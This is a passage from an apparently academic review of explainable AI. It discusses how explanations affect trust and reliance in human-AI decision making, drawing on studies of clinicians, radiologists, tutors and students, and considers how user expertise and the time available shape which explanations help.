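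These examples show that one accuracy figure isn't enough, but they don't show that anyone needs an explanation. The lender could find the same pattern by calculating accuracy separately for each group. Jacovi and colleagues also note that calibrated probabilities, which match how often the model is right, can have this effect. An explanation is more useful when nobody knows which groups to compare, as when the readable pneumonia model revealed patterns nobody had noticed.

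Lipton's doubts about ease are also only partly justified. People who feel uneasy with a good model may ignore advice that would have helped them, so making them comfortable has a practical benefit. But feeling comfortable with a bad model does harm, so ease is useful only to the extent that people feel more at ease with better models.

### Trust in what, and for what reason

Researchers usually follow John Lee and Katrina See (2004) in defining trust as an attitude. A person trusts a system if they expect it to help them achieve their goals when they are uncertain and have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. People can rely on a system they don't trust. For example, a nurse may distrust an alert but still follow it under hospital rules. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues,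 2023) describes an early example from 1994, in which Bauhs and Cooke found that information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the system is. People who trust a system too much over-rely on it, following it when it is wrong or worse than their own judgement, while those who trust it too little ignore it when it would have helped. Mehrotra and colleagues trace both concerns to 1980s automation, when users often accepted advice from decision aids even if it was clearly wrong. They found that researchers still had no single definition of "appropriate" trust.

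A system can deserve trust for one purpose but not another. Jacovi and colleagues therefore argue that all trust in AI is contractual, meaning that a person trusts a model to do something specific. The contract might be that the model will be accurate on patients like those in the training data, or that it will not discriminate by race. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can fulfill it. A person trusts the model if they believe it can fulfill the contract and accept the risk that it will not.

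Clinicians' trust also seems to depend on the task. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed 14 intensive-care clinicians in Australia. One senior doctor would trust an alert system to list the patients to see first, but not to choose a drug or a dose. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025), clinicians at a Danish online clinic were willing to rely on a model for low-risk work, such as screening patients before an interview, if it had safeguards like flagging a risk of suicide. Researchers who ask only "Do you trust this model?" would miss these distinctions.

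The requirement of risk also rules out many experiments as tests of trust. Participants who already know the answer to a question, or who lose nothing when the model is wrong, are not depending on the model. Jacovi and colleagues thought that only two or three of the seven datasets in a popular benchmark for explanations of language models involved enough effort and risk to make trust a meaningful question.

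Trust can also be right for the wrong reason. A developer with a large budget will often produce both an accurate model and a polished interface. If users trust the model because of the interface, they will go on trusting it when its accuracy falls. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted only if the model's trustworthiness is what causes it, and suggest a test:

1. Measure how much people trust the model.
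2. Make the model better or worse at keeping the contract.
3. Measure trust again.

Suppose people rate their trust in a diagnostic model at 6 out of 7, and researchers then alter the model so that it makes three times as many mistakes. If the rating falls to 3 as people continue to use it, much of their trust was warranted, meaning that it depended on the model's quality. If the rating stays at 6, the trust came from something else. Jacovi and colleagues mention that people sometimes call warranted trust "calibrated", but warranted trust is a stricter requirement. People who trust an excellent model because of its interface have the right amount of trust, but they would trust a worse version with the same interface just as much.

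Warranted trust can come from evidence about how a model behaves, such as test results, or from seeing that it reasons as it should. Jacovi and colleagues call these extrinsic and intrinsic trust. Explanations contribute mainly to intrinsic trust, which requires the user to understand how the model reaches its decisions, so a plausible but unfaithful explanation cannot warrant it. The user also needs some idea of what good reasoning looks like, which a layperson may not have. Even then, agreement with the user's expectations is an imperfect sign of quality, because the user may make the same mistakes as the model.

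### Why more trust is not the goal

Jacovi and colleagues argue that explanations should increase trust in models that deserve it and distrust in models that don't, whereas papers often say simply that explanations should increase trust. LIME, for example, gave people a good reason to trust the newsgroup classifier less by showing that it relied on words such as "Posting". A study that counted only increases in trust as successes would have recorded this as a failure.

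An experiment in which explanations raise trust is difficult to interpret unless the researchers also report whether the model was trustworthy. The added trust was probably helpful if people had been ignoring a model that was usually right, but harmful if the model was wrong in the cases they saw. Researchers could include both good and bad models, or correct and incorrect outputs, and check whether explanations help people tell them apart.

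### What trust questionnaires measure

Most researchers measure trust in AI with questionnaires. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 89% of publications on the subject use them and that more than half change the original wording. Rewording can change what a questionnaire measures, but researchers rarely check whether it has. Jian, Bisantz and Drury designed the most popular questionnaire in 2000 for automation in general. People rate seven positive statements, such as "I am confident in the system", and five negative ones about distrust, each from 1 to 7. In the original work, trust and distrust had a correlation of about −0.95, so Jian and colleagues treated them as opposite ends of one scale.

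Scharowski and colleagues tested this with 1,485 people in the United States. Each participant watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. In one video the system worked well, and in the other it failed. The failing chatbot said that 50 was bigger than 5,000 and that the sky was brown, and the failing car did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing.

The answers fit two separate factors, trust and distrust, better than a single scale. On one standard measure of misfit, which should be below 0.06, the single scale scored 0.157 and the two-factor model scored 0.103. The two-factor model was still too high on that measure but passed on two others. The correlation between trust and distrust was −0.70. An earlier validation for automation, by Spain and colleagues, also found two factors.

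A single trust score can hide differences between users. To calculate it, researchers reverse the five distrust ratings, so that 1 becomes 7, and average them with the seven trust ratings. Someone who has never used a chatbot might have no reason to trust or distrust it and answer 1 to every item. Their score is (7 × 1 + 5 × 7)/12 = 3.5. An experienced user who trusts the chatbot to write poems but always checks its scientific references might average 5 on the trust items and 6.6 on the distrust items, which becomes 1.4 when reversed. Their score is (7 × 5 + 5 × 1.4)/12, which is also 3.5. Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting trust and distrust scores separately.

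It is less clear that trust and distrust are different attitudes. All the trust items are positive and all the distrust items are negative, so the two factors may partly reflect how people respond to the wording. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that positive emotions correlated 0.41 with trust and only −0.17 with distrust, when exact opposites should give correlations of about the same size. But a wording effect could also produce this pattern if people tend to answer positive questions alike.

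Questionnaire scores did differ with the quality of the systems. Average trust was 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, while distrust rose from 2.31 to 4.81. This resembles the test that Jacovi and colleagues proposed, but the bad chatbot's failures were obvious. The result doesn't show that scores would differ between a model that is wrong in 5% of cases and one that is wrong in 15%.

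### Measuring reliance

Because reliance is behaviour, researchers can measure it without asking people how they feel. For numerical estimates, they often use the weight of advice. A person makes a first estimate, sees the model's estimate, and then gives a final one. The weight is

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final} - \text{first}|}{|\text{model} - \text{first}|}.$$

Weight of advice is 0 if the person ignores the model's estimate and 1 if they adopt it. Researchers have used it in medicine and in experiments where people estimate apartment prices.

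Suppose a clinician estimates from an ultrasound image that a fetus is 200 days old. The model estimates 220 days, and the clinician changes the estimate to 210. The weight of advice is 10/20 = 0.5. If the true age is 205 days, the clinician was initially off by 5 days and the model by 15. The final estimate is still off by 5 days, now in the other direction. Neither the weight of advice nor the change in error would show that the clinician had relied on the less accurate source.

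The formula also gives 0.5 to a clinician who reacts to the model by moving away from it, from 200 to 190. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, avoid this by leaving out the absolute values, which gives a weight of −0.5. They also classify each decision by comparing the model's error with that of the clinician's first estimate:

- Appropriate reliance: the clinician moves towards the model when it is closer to the truth, or does not when it is further away.
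- Under-reliance: the model is closer, but the clinician does not move towards it.
- Over-reliance: the model is not closer, but the clinician moves towards it anyway.

The clinician who moved from 200 to 210 therefore over-relied on the model. This classification depends on whether the model was more accurate than the clinician's first estimate, not on whether moving improved the estimate. It can be too harsh, because a compromise between two estimates can be better than either. If the true age were 208 days, the move would still count as over-reliance, even though the final estimate would be off by only 2 days, compared with 8 for the first estimate and 12 for the model.

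### Explanations for ten clinicians

Nicolson and colleagues used these measures to test the common hypothesis that explanations increase trust, which increases reliance and so improves performance. They recruited nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar in the UK. Each estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head, in three stages at least 24 hours apart. The participants first worked without the model, then saw its estimate as a range of about two weeks, and finally saw both the estimate and an explanation.

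The explanation compared parts of the new image with parts of training images, using heatmaps to mark the relevant areas. The implied reasoning was that the fetus looked about 30 weeks old because this region resembled one in a 30-week fetus. Sonographers normally measure the head and look up the result on a growth chart, so they were not used to judging age by eye.

| Measure | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
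|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean error, in days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence in own estimate (1–5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1–5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| "I distrust the algorithm" (1–5) | – | 2.50 | 3.10 |

The predictions reduced the mean error by about a third. Adding explanations reduced it by another 1.4 days, which was not statistically significant. Trust and reliance did not change significantly either, and if anything the clinicians became more distrustful. The only significant change in the table between the last two stages was the small rise in confidence, which may have come from practice, since everyone went through the stages in the same order.

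The study had only ten participants, so its results can't rule out a useful effect. Nicolson and colleagues report the change in error for each clinician, and a 95% confidence interval calculated from those ten figures runs from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a worsening of 1.7 days. The study also tested only one type of explanation, which some clinicians found confusing.

Individual results varied widely around the average. Six clinicians became more accurate with explanations and four became less accurate, with changes ranging from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. One of those who improved most said that seeing where the model was looking increased their trust and understanding. This clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% of images. Another said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped revealing the model's predictions.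 Their agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. Clinicians who said the explanations were helpful tended to have improved, but Nicolson and colleagues found nothing in the earlier questionnaires, including years of experience, that predicted who would benefit.

One clinician shared Lipton's view that accuracy is enough, commenting that no further explanation was necessary if the algorithm "has been proven to be accurate". In this experiment, clinicians would have done better on average by copying the model's estimates, since its mean error was 9.4 days and theirs was 14.3. Under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance in the last stage. More trust would probably have helped most of these clinicians, but the explanations did not reliably increase it.

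### Why reviews find more trust

These results seem to conflict with a much larger body of research. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 33 that explicitly measured trust or confidence, 24 found that explanations increased it, 7 had mixed results, 1 found no effect and 1 found a decrease.

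Most of the conflict disappears when we look at what those studies measured. They used self-reported trust scales, surveys about accepting new technology, and ratings of how plausible the explanations looked. A clinician can find a heatmap plausible without trusting the model or acting on its output. Twenty of the 51 studies also had no comparison condition. In one of these, a survey by Karagoz and colleagues, 97 clinicians gave high trust ratings to heatmaps of chest X-rays, but we can't tell how they would have rated the same model without the heatmaps.

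Most of the studies were also small, with a median of ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues judged about 60% of all the studies to be at high risk of bias. The largest, by Mertes and colleagues, randomly assigned 118 people to one of three types of explanation, and counterfactuals produced the most trust. But the participants were not medical experts. They also all received some kind of explanation, so the experiment does not show whether explanations increase trust.

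Counting an increase in trust as a "positive" result is also a problem. In the one negative result, from Gulum and colleagues, ten radiologists lost trust because the explanations located prostate lesions poorly. This loss of trust may have been justified if the explanations reflected the model accurately. Otherwise, the radiologists were right to distrust the explanations, but not necessarily the model.

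The results look much less favourable when researchers test what clinicians do. Jin and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade brain tumours from MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the model's predictions, and then to 88.5% with heatmaps, which was not a significant further gain. Nicolson and colleagues found a very similar pattern. Only six studies in the review explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases that the model got wrong. Two had positive results, one was mixed, one found no effect and two were negative. In one of the negative studies, by Bergomi and colleagues, clinicians followed the model in 86% of cases, even when its output was deliberately wrong.

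Both positive safety results came from Cabitza and colleagues, who designed their systems to make doctors think more carefully. One system gave evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases. The results are encouraging, but the studies had only 10 and 16 participants, and people may skip such comparisons if checking them takes too much effort.

Reviews of trust also differ in their findings. Rosenbacke and colleagues, in a review cited by Kelly and colleagues, found that explanations could raise clinicians' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending partly on whether the explanations were clear and relevant.

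A newer experiment has a proper comparison, but it is still unclear what the higher trust means. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 online participants seven charts or heatmaps explaining a model's behaviour, with and without text written by GPT-5.6 Sol. The text raised agreement with a statement about understanding the model by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and trust in its prediction by 0.26. Nearly all of the rise in trust was associated with the rise in perceived understanding. Truss and colleagues accept that participants may really have understood more, or that logical-sounding text may only have made them feel they did. They did not test comprehension or reliance, so both explanations remain possible.

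The texts also contained more than explanations, because the prompt told GPT-5.6 Sol to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. The text about faulty circuit boards, for example, said that heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. That improvement in performance is a reason to trust the system, but it doesn't explain how the model works. Some of the extra trust may therefore have come from the kind of accuracy figure that Lipton thought would make interpretability unnecessary.

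### When two explanations disagree

Rahman and colleagues tested whether clinicians are troubled when two methods explain the same prediction differently, as they should be if trust depended mainly on explanations. In their interviews, they showed seven doctors and seven nurses a prototype that warns up to eight hours in advance that a patient may deteriorate. For each warning, two explanation methods each listed the three factors that had contributed most. For one patient, one method's top factor matched the vital sign that had set off the alarm, but none of the other method's factors matched it. For another patient, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

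The clinicians were not very concerned about disagreement between explanations, provided the warning was accurate. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse said she would take a warning seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", because the staff would then examine the patient themselves. Three pointed out that different explanations could lead to the same clinical decision. Disagreement might matter more for a recommendation that clinicians cannot check so easily at the bedside.

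Twelve of the 14 also said they trusted the system more when it agreed with their own understanding of the patient. One doctor preferred the method that "fits with my ground truth". Such agreement is a sensible way to judge a claim about a patient, but it does not show which method describes the model correctly. A clinician who always chooses the more familiar explanation could miss the one that reveals a fault in the model.

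Rahman and colleagues used only correct warnings and recorded what clinicians said rather than what they did. Their results suggest that clinicians will tolerate conflicting explanations from a system they believe to be accurate, but do not show whether a conflict would help clinicians notice a false warning.

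## How the user's expertise changes the explanation needed

Clinicians can use medical knowledge to check an alert against their own understanding of the patient. An engineer with no medical training couldn't do this, but might recognise a fault in how the software handles missing measurements. Both are experts, but they would look for different things in an explanation.

Expertise can mean knowledge of the subject, of machine learning, or of the particular task. An emergency doctor and a radiologist both know medicine, but the radiologist has much more training in reading X-rays. A data scientist may know how the model works but be unable to read an X-ray. Two studies of "experts" can therefore get different results just because their participants have different kinds of knowledge.

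Studies can also disagree because they measured different things. Preference is what people say about an explanation, comprehension is what they can correctly work out about the model from it, and performance is how well they do their task with it. A doctor might like an explanation, misunderstand it, and still make the right diagnosis.

### Three types of knowledge in three contexts

Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object to placing users on a single scale from novice to expert, because such a scale doesn't specify what they are expert in. They also object to sorting people by role, since some earlier schemes have a category for "consumers" of a model's output that could include both a doctor and a patient.

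One framework distinguishes three types of knowledge. Formal knowledge is the kind of theory people learn from textbooks. Instrumental knowledge is the ability to apply theory with tools, which people acquire through practice. Personal knowledge comes from experience and includes memories, values and tricks of the trade. Each type can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the "milieu", which means both the immediate surroundings, such as a clinic, and the wider society.

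The resulting grid has nine cells. This version shows where a data scientist, a radiologist and a patient might fit if they all dealt with a model that reads chest X-rays.

| Context | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Data scientist: how training works | Data scientist: software for building models | Data scientist: which settings usually work |
| Subject of the data | Radiologist: anatomy and disease | Radiologist: scanners and image viewers | Radiologist: past cases. Patient: own symptoms and medical history |
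| Milieu | Possibly none of them, though a medical ethicist would fit here | All three: everyday systems such as virtual assistants | Radiologist: how the hospital works at night. Patient: what treatment would mean at home |

The patient would be at the bottom of a scale from novice to expert, but the grid shows that the patient has knowledge the others lack. For example, if the model marks an old lung scar as a new disease, the patient may be the only one who remembers the injury that caused it.

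Knowledge can also carry over from one context to another. Suresh and colleagues cite interviews by Cai and colleagues in which medical practitioners wanted an introduction to AI but already knew from other clinical technology that a model's output would not be perfect. Training can change how people interpret the same number. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier fieldwork in which business analysts took a model's accuracy score as a sign that it was good or bad overall, while data scientists thought about which types of error it made.

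Suresh and colleagues consider what people need from an explanation separately from what they know. They list seven objectives, including improving a model, justifying a decision to someone else, learning about the subject and contesting a decision. Earlier schemes mostly assigned improving the model to developers, but a patient who notices the scar also wants the model corrected. A data scientist who becomes a patient will probably want to know whether to have the treatment, like any other patient. Expertise therefore helps more in deciding how to word an explanation than in deciding what it should cover.

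To test the framework, Suresh and colleagues used it to classify the users and needs in 58 papers. Practical knowledge of machine learning appeared in 23 of them, and formal knowledge of the milieu in only four. This classification is useful for finding neglected groups, but it is a weak test because some of the papers had helped to shape the framework, and because a framework can classify every user without predicting which explanation they will understand.

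### Why a longer explanation can be easier

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested that experience lets people group more information into a single cognitive chunk. A clinician may group autism and ADHD together as developmental conditions, while someone else has to remember two unrelated names. If the number of chunks limits understanding more than the number of words, experts should be able to follow longer explanations, as long as the details form groups they already know.

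They also suggested that experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one. This claim is about preference, while the argument about chunks is mainly about comprehension. Both were hypotheses, like their other factors.

Suppose a model finds signs of heart failure on a chest X-ray. It could give a radiologist this explanation: "Enlarged heart, upper-lobe diversion, Kerley B lines and pleural effusions on both sides, consistent with heart failure." To get the same information, a patient would need the terms explained. The table counts each separate fact as one chunk.

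| Radiologist's term | What the patient needs to know | Chunks for the radiologist | Chunks for the patient |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Enlarged heart | The heart takes up more than half the width of the chest. It normally takes up less. | 1 | 2 |
| Upper-lobe diversion | The blood vessels at the top of the lungs look wider than those at the bottom. In a person standing up, it is normally the other way round. | 1 | 2 |
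| Kerley B lines | There are short lines at the edges of the lungs. They can be a sign of fluid in the lung tissue. | 1 | 2 |
| Pleural effusions on both sides | Fluid has collected around the lungs. It is on both sides. | 1 | 2 |
| Heart failure | The heart is not pumping well enough. This makes fluid build up in the lungs. | 1 | 2 |
| Total | | 5 | 10 |

An experienced radiologist may recognise the four signs as one familiar pattern, which would leave only two chunks, the pattern and the diagnosis. Adding another typical sign of heart failure would then make the explanation longer without adding a chunk for the radiologist, though it would probably add two more chunks for the patient.

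Most patients would be better off with a shorter version: "Your heart is not pumping well enough, and fluid has built up in and around your lungs." This has only two chunks and is easier to read, but it leaves out most of the signs that a radiologist would want to check on the image. The radiologist may well find it less useful than the longer version.

The exact counts are debatable, since some patients would take "fluid around both lungs" as a single fact. Nobody can observe chunks directly, which is a more serious problem. If researchers infer that radiologists have larger chunks because radiologists find an explanation easy, they can't then use the larger chunks to explain why it was easy. They need separate evidence, such as a test in which radiologists and laypeople see a list of signs for a few seconds and then try to recall it. If the theory is right, radiologists should have a large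 advantage when the signs form a typical pattern and a smaller one when the signs are a random mixture.

The way an explanation divides up information can matter even among people with the same expertise. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) gives the example of predicting bicycle rentals, where the effect of the hour depends on whether it is a working day. One kind of readable model, similar to the one Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, spreads the effect of the hour over one curve and seven two-dimensional surfaces. CALM, the paper's new kind of model, uses only two curves, one for working days and one for days off. Unlike most studies of expertise, the paper's user study tested comprehension. Its 25 participants answered questions more accurately from CALM plots than from the other model's heatmaps. Everyone used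 both, so a difference in expertise between groups cannot explain the result.

### Arrows on chest X-rays

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, tested whether explanations help people more when they know less about the task. They analyzed results from 222 physicians in the United States and Canada, who were either radiologists or specialists in internal or emergency medicine. Since all were physicians, the groups differed mainly in their training in medical images.

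Each physician reviewed eight chest X-rays, along with written findings and a suggested diagnosis. For half the cases, the advice included arrows pointing to the relevant area. Some physicians read that the advice came from an AI system, and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. In fact, a senior radiologist had prepared all the findings, diagnoses and arrows. The experiment shows how physicians respond to a good explanation labeled as AI advice, but it did not test whether real models produce explanations this good.

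Gaube and colleagues analysed six of the cases, because the other two had appeared without arrows. Arrows raised accuracy by 5.66 percentage points among the non-radiologists (p = 0.042) and by 3.41 points among the radiologists (p = 0.120). Each p-value tests whether arrows had an effect within one group, not whether the effects differ between groups, so these results do not establish that only the non-radiologists benefited or that they benefited more.

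A rough calculation can fill the gap. The two effects differ by 2.25 points. The p-values imply standard errors of about 2.78 points for the non-radiologists and 2.19 for the radiologists, so the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{2.78^2 + 2.19^2} \approx 3.54.$$

This gives a 95% confidence interval from about −4.7 to 9.2 points, so the arrows may have helped the non-radiologists much more or the radiologists somewhat more. Gaube and colleagues recruited 117 non-radiologists and 106 radiologists, fewer than the 128 of each they had planned, and they acknowledge that the study could have missed small effects.

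If there is a real difference, it has at least two possible causes. One is that radiologists had little room to improve, since they were already right in 94.6% of cases when they saw arrows and believed the advice came from AI. On the most difficult case, arrows seemed to help them considerably. The other is that radiologists don't need arrows because they already know where to look from the written findings. This would fit the theory of chunks, because a phrase that a radiologist immediately connects with a place on the image may take an emergency doctor some effort to interpret. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

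"Accuracy" here means how often physicians agreed with the suggested diagnosis. The advice was always correct, so anyone who agreed every time would have scored 100%. The arrows may have helped physicians see the disease, or just made them more willing to accept the advice. In an earlier study with the same X-rays, physicians often failed to reject incorrect advice, and an arrow pointing at the wrong place might make that problem worse.

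The results for preference were similar to those for performance. On a seven-point scale, non-radiologists rated the quality of advice 0.24 points higher with arrows (p = 0.011), and radiologists rated it 0.11 points higher (p = 0.195). Confidence hardly changed in either group. Gaube and colleagues did not test comprehension.

### Numbers without labels

To study the effect of machine learning knowledge, Ehsan and colleagues recruited 96 students from an undergraduate AI course and 83 people online who reported no knowledge of programming or AI. The two groups were similar in age and education.

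Participants imagined they were stranded space explorers and watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots moved identically but explained themselves differently. One gave reasons in ordinary language. Another only announced its moves, for example "I will move right". The third displayed Q-values, which estimate how good each available action is, and always took the action with the highest value. Participants did not learn what the numbers were or which action each one belonged to.

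Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including intelligence, understandability and their confidence in the robot's ability. Overall, the robot that gave reasons did best with both groups. The groups differed more over the other two. The AI students' odds of giving the robot with numbers a higher rank were about 2.15 times those of the other participants. The students found it the least understandable of the three but ranked it as more intelligent than the robot that announced its moves.

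*Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) reports that AI students associated numbers with logical thinking, and one wrote that mathematics had "an aura of intelligence". Many thought they would be able to act on the numbers later, even if they could not make sense of them yet. This was too optimistic, because the numbers were Q-values, which show which action the robot rates highest but not why. Some people without AI training also thought the robot must be intelligent, but because they could not understand it.

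Both papers conclude that the two groups had unwarranted faith in numbers, but the evidence is much stronger for the AI students. People without AI training showed no overall preference between the robots on intelligence, and had less confidence in the robot with numbers than in the one that announced its moves. Their written comments show that the numbers impressed some of them, but the rankings don't suggest this was typical.

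More surprisingly, AI training did not protect the students. It may even have made them more vulnerable, because they had learned that numbers like these usually mean something. Some may have guessed that the numbers were Q-values, since they had taken exams on the method behind the robots. But even those who guessed correctly would not have known which number went with which action.

The experiment measured only preferences and impressions. Participants said how understandable the robots were, but did not have to predict a robot's next move. They also made no decisions that depended on a robot being right, so Ehsan and colleagues could not measure over-reliance.

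### Tutors and other people's praise

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how well people performed when some of the advice they received was wrong. After studying a short guide with examples, 47 trained tutors and 48 people from the recruitment site Prolific judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Effective praise is specific and recognises effort, so "good job" does not qualify.

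Participants then judged 20 pieces of praise in each of five conditions. They had no help in one condition, and in the other four they saw GPT-4's verdict alone, with its written reasoning, with the relevant words highlighted, or with both. The verdict was right for 16 of the 20 pieces in each set.

Chen and colleagues conclude that novices over-relied on the AI and experts under-relied on it. They measured over-reliance as the share of mistakes on items the AI got wrong, and under-reliance as the share of mistakes on items it got right. Over-reliance was 74.4% for the Prolific group and 66.0% for the tutors, while under-reliance was 13.1% and 19.5%, respectively.

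These averages include the condition without AI, in which people made many mistakes but had no verdict to rely on. It is clearer to report that condition separately from the average of the other four.

| Share of mistakes | Tutors, no AI | Tutors, with AI | Prolific, no AI | Prolific, with AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| On items the AI got wrong | 51.6% | 69.6% | 53.6% | 79.6% |
| On items the AI got right | 25.1% | 18.1% | 22.3% | 10.8% |

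The AI's wrong verdicts raised the share of mistakes by 18 percentage points among tutors and 26 among the Prolific group, while its right verdicts reduced it by 7 and 11.5 points respectively. The tutors seem to have paid less attention to the AI than the Prolific group did, whether it was right or wrong. But they still made the same mistake as the AI on most of the items it got wrong, so it would be misleading to say only that experts under-relied on it.

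With AI, the Prolific group was right 75.5% of the time and the tutors 71.6%. Both would have done better by always accepting the verdict, which would have given them 80%. The Prolific group's advantage came from following an AI that was usually right. Let $a$ be the share of verdicts that are right, and suppose people's rates of mistakes stay as they are in the table. The two groups would then be equally accurate when

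$$0.819a + 0.304(1-a) = 0.892a + 0.204(1-a),$$

which gives $a \approx 0.58$. With an AI that was right less often than this, the tutors' greater caution would have been an advantage.

The tutors' expertise in this task is also doubtful. Despite their professional training in tutoring, they judged praise correctly 69.6% of the time without AI, compared with 71.4% for the Prolific group, and the difference was not significant. The accuracy gain from AI did not differ significantly between the groups either. The tutors were also much younger, with an average age of 22 compared with 39. Their caution may have come from confidence in their training, from their age, or from another difference between the groups.

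The study offers even less support for giving tutors and non-tutors different explanations. Written reasoning made people more likely to follow the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong, while highlighting had no clear effect on reliance. Neither significantly changed accuracy. When they saw only a verdict, tutors already made mistakes on 66.0% of the items the AI got wrong and non-tutors on 75.5%, so Chen and colleagues mostly found a difference in how people respond to advice. Years of experience also didn't predict which clinicians in Nicolson and colleagues' study would benefit from explanations.

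### Lower ratings from experts

In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) found that experts rated technical explanations as less comprehensible than beginners did, though experts might be expected to find them more comprehensible if they can handle more detail. Their system answers questions in ordinary language about the parts of a neural network, such as which parts are associated with smiling faces. Fifteen people, whom they divided into beginners, intermediates and experts, made 612 evaluations of its answers on a five-point scale.

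Beginners gave higher average ratings than experts to answers about a network that generates faces (4.17 versus 3.76) and one that classifies images of animals and vehicles (4.40 versus 3.75). On comprehensibility alone, beginners gave the answers about the second network 4.48, compared with 3.69 from experts. But beginners may feel they understand an answer because they don't notice what is missing from it. Ratings of comprehensibility are preferences, and the study did not test comprehension.

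Chouman and colleagues regard the lower ratings as appropriate scepticism from people who know more. Experts rated the correctness of the answers about faces at 3.63, compared with 4.29 from beginners, although in an automatic check more than 94% of the statistics in the system's answers matched its stored data. The researchers' interpretation is plausible, but the study can't show whether the experts noticed errors that such a check would miss or were just stricter in general.

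The raters also agreed very little with one another. A standard measure of agreement, for which 1 is perfect, averaged about 0.06 for each network. Chouman and colleagues argue that this reflects the experts' consistently stricter standards, not random disagreement. If stricter standards were the whole explanation, raters should still have ranked the qualities of the answers in the same order, because giving lower marks throughout doesn't change the ranking. Agreement on the ranking was only 0.26 for one network and 0.08 for the other, again out of 1. With 15 people across three levels of expertise, one or two harsh experts could also account for much of the gap.

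### Explanations for a user profile

Language models make it easy to write a separate explanation for each kind of reader. A developer can give a language model a feature attribution and ask for one explanation for a radiologist and another for a patient. The language model can define unfamiliar terms and group details into categories the reader already knows. This could help because, as Ehsan and colleagues describe, developers tend to design explanations as if users were like themselves.

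Tailoring explanations to users' expertise is worthwhile only if different groups do better with different explanations. The experiments on expertise give less reason to tailor than they first appear to, because one group may benefit more from an explanation than another even when the same explanation is best for both. The arrows did not make radiologists less accurate, so a hospital could show them to every doctor. The robot that gave reasons in ordinary language did best with both AI students and people without AI training.

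Some invented results show the difference. Suppose radiologists and patients read both versions of an explanation and answer questions about the model.

| Correct answers | Specialist version | Plain version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Radiologists | 90% | 85% |
| Patients | 40% | 70% |

Tailoring helps here because each group does better with the version written for it. If the radiologists had scored 90% with both versions, the plain one would have been enough for everybody, even though only the patients gained from it. Researchers cannot distinguish these two cases if they give each group only its own version.

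An easier test is to ask readers which profile a text was meant for. If they can't tell, the tailoring has probably changed very little. But they may be able to tell from the vocabulary alone. The words "Kerley B lines" would identify the radiologist's version even if the rest of the explanation were wrong. The test can therefore confirm that a language model has followed an instruction about style, but it doesn't measure comprehension or performance. Ratings don't show whether readers understand more either, because, as Truss and colleagues accept about their own results, readers may only feel that they do.

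A profile such as "patient" also mixes up knowledge and needs, which Suresh and colleagues wanted to keep separate. One patient might be a retired nurse who wants to contest the diagnosis, and another might know no medicine and want to know what happens next. Asking users what they know and what they want to learn is probably more useful than guessing both from a profile.

Tailoring can also make an explanation less faithful. Suppose an X-ray classifier relies partly on a hospital's label in the corner of the image. A language model explaining the classifier's output to radiologists might leave out the label because it has no medical meaning, and focus on the lungs. Radiologists would probably prefer this version, since it confirms what they know, but it would hide a serious fault in the classifier. Wording and detail can vary between readers, but every version should include any important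 influence on the output. Developers can check this by comparing each version with the original attribution before showing it to anyone.

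## How the time available changes the explanation needed

A radiologist may have a few seconds for an explanation when working in the emergency department, but an afternoon when auditing the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim expected such situations to need different explanations, just as a bedside decision and a scientific study would. Guidotti and colleagues added that a simple explanation is preferable when a disaster is imminent, while someone processing a loan might prefer a more complex and exhaustive one.

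A person in a hurry might do just as well with no explanation, or might ignore even a simple one. The 2018 survey by Guidotti and colleagues found no timed experiments, though some papers used the size of the model instead, such as the number of rules or the depth of a tree. In the same month, however, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) described experiments that timed people as they checked recommendations against sets of rules.

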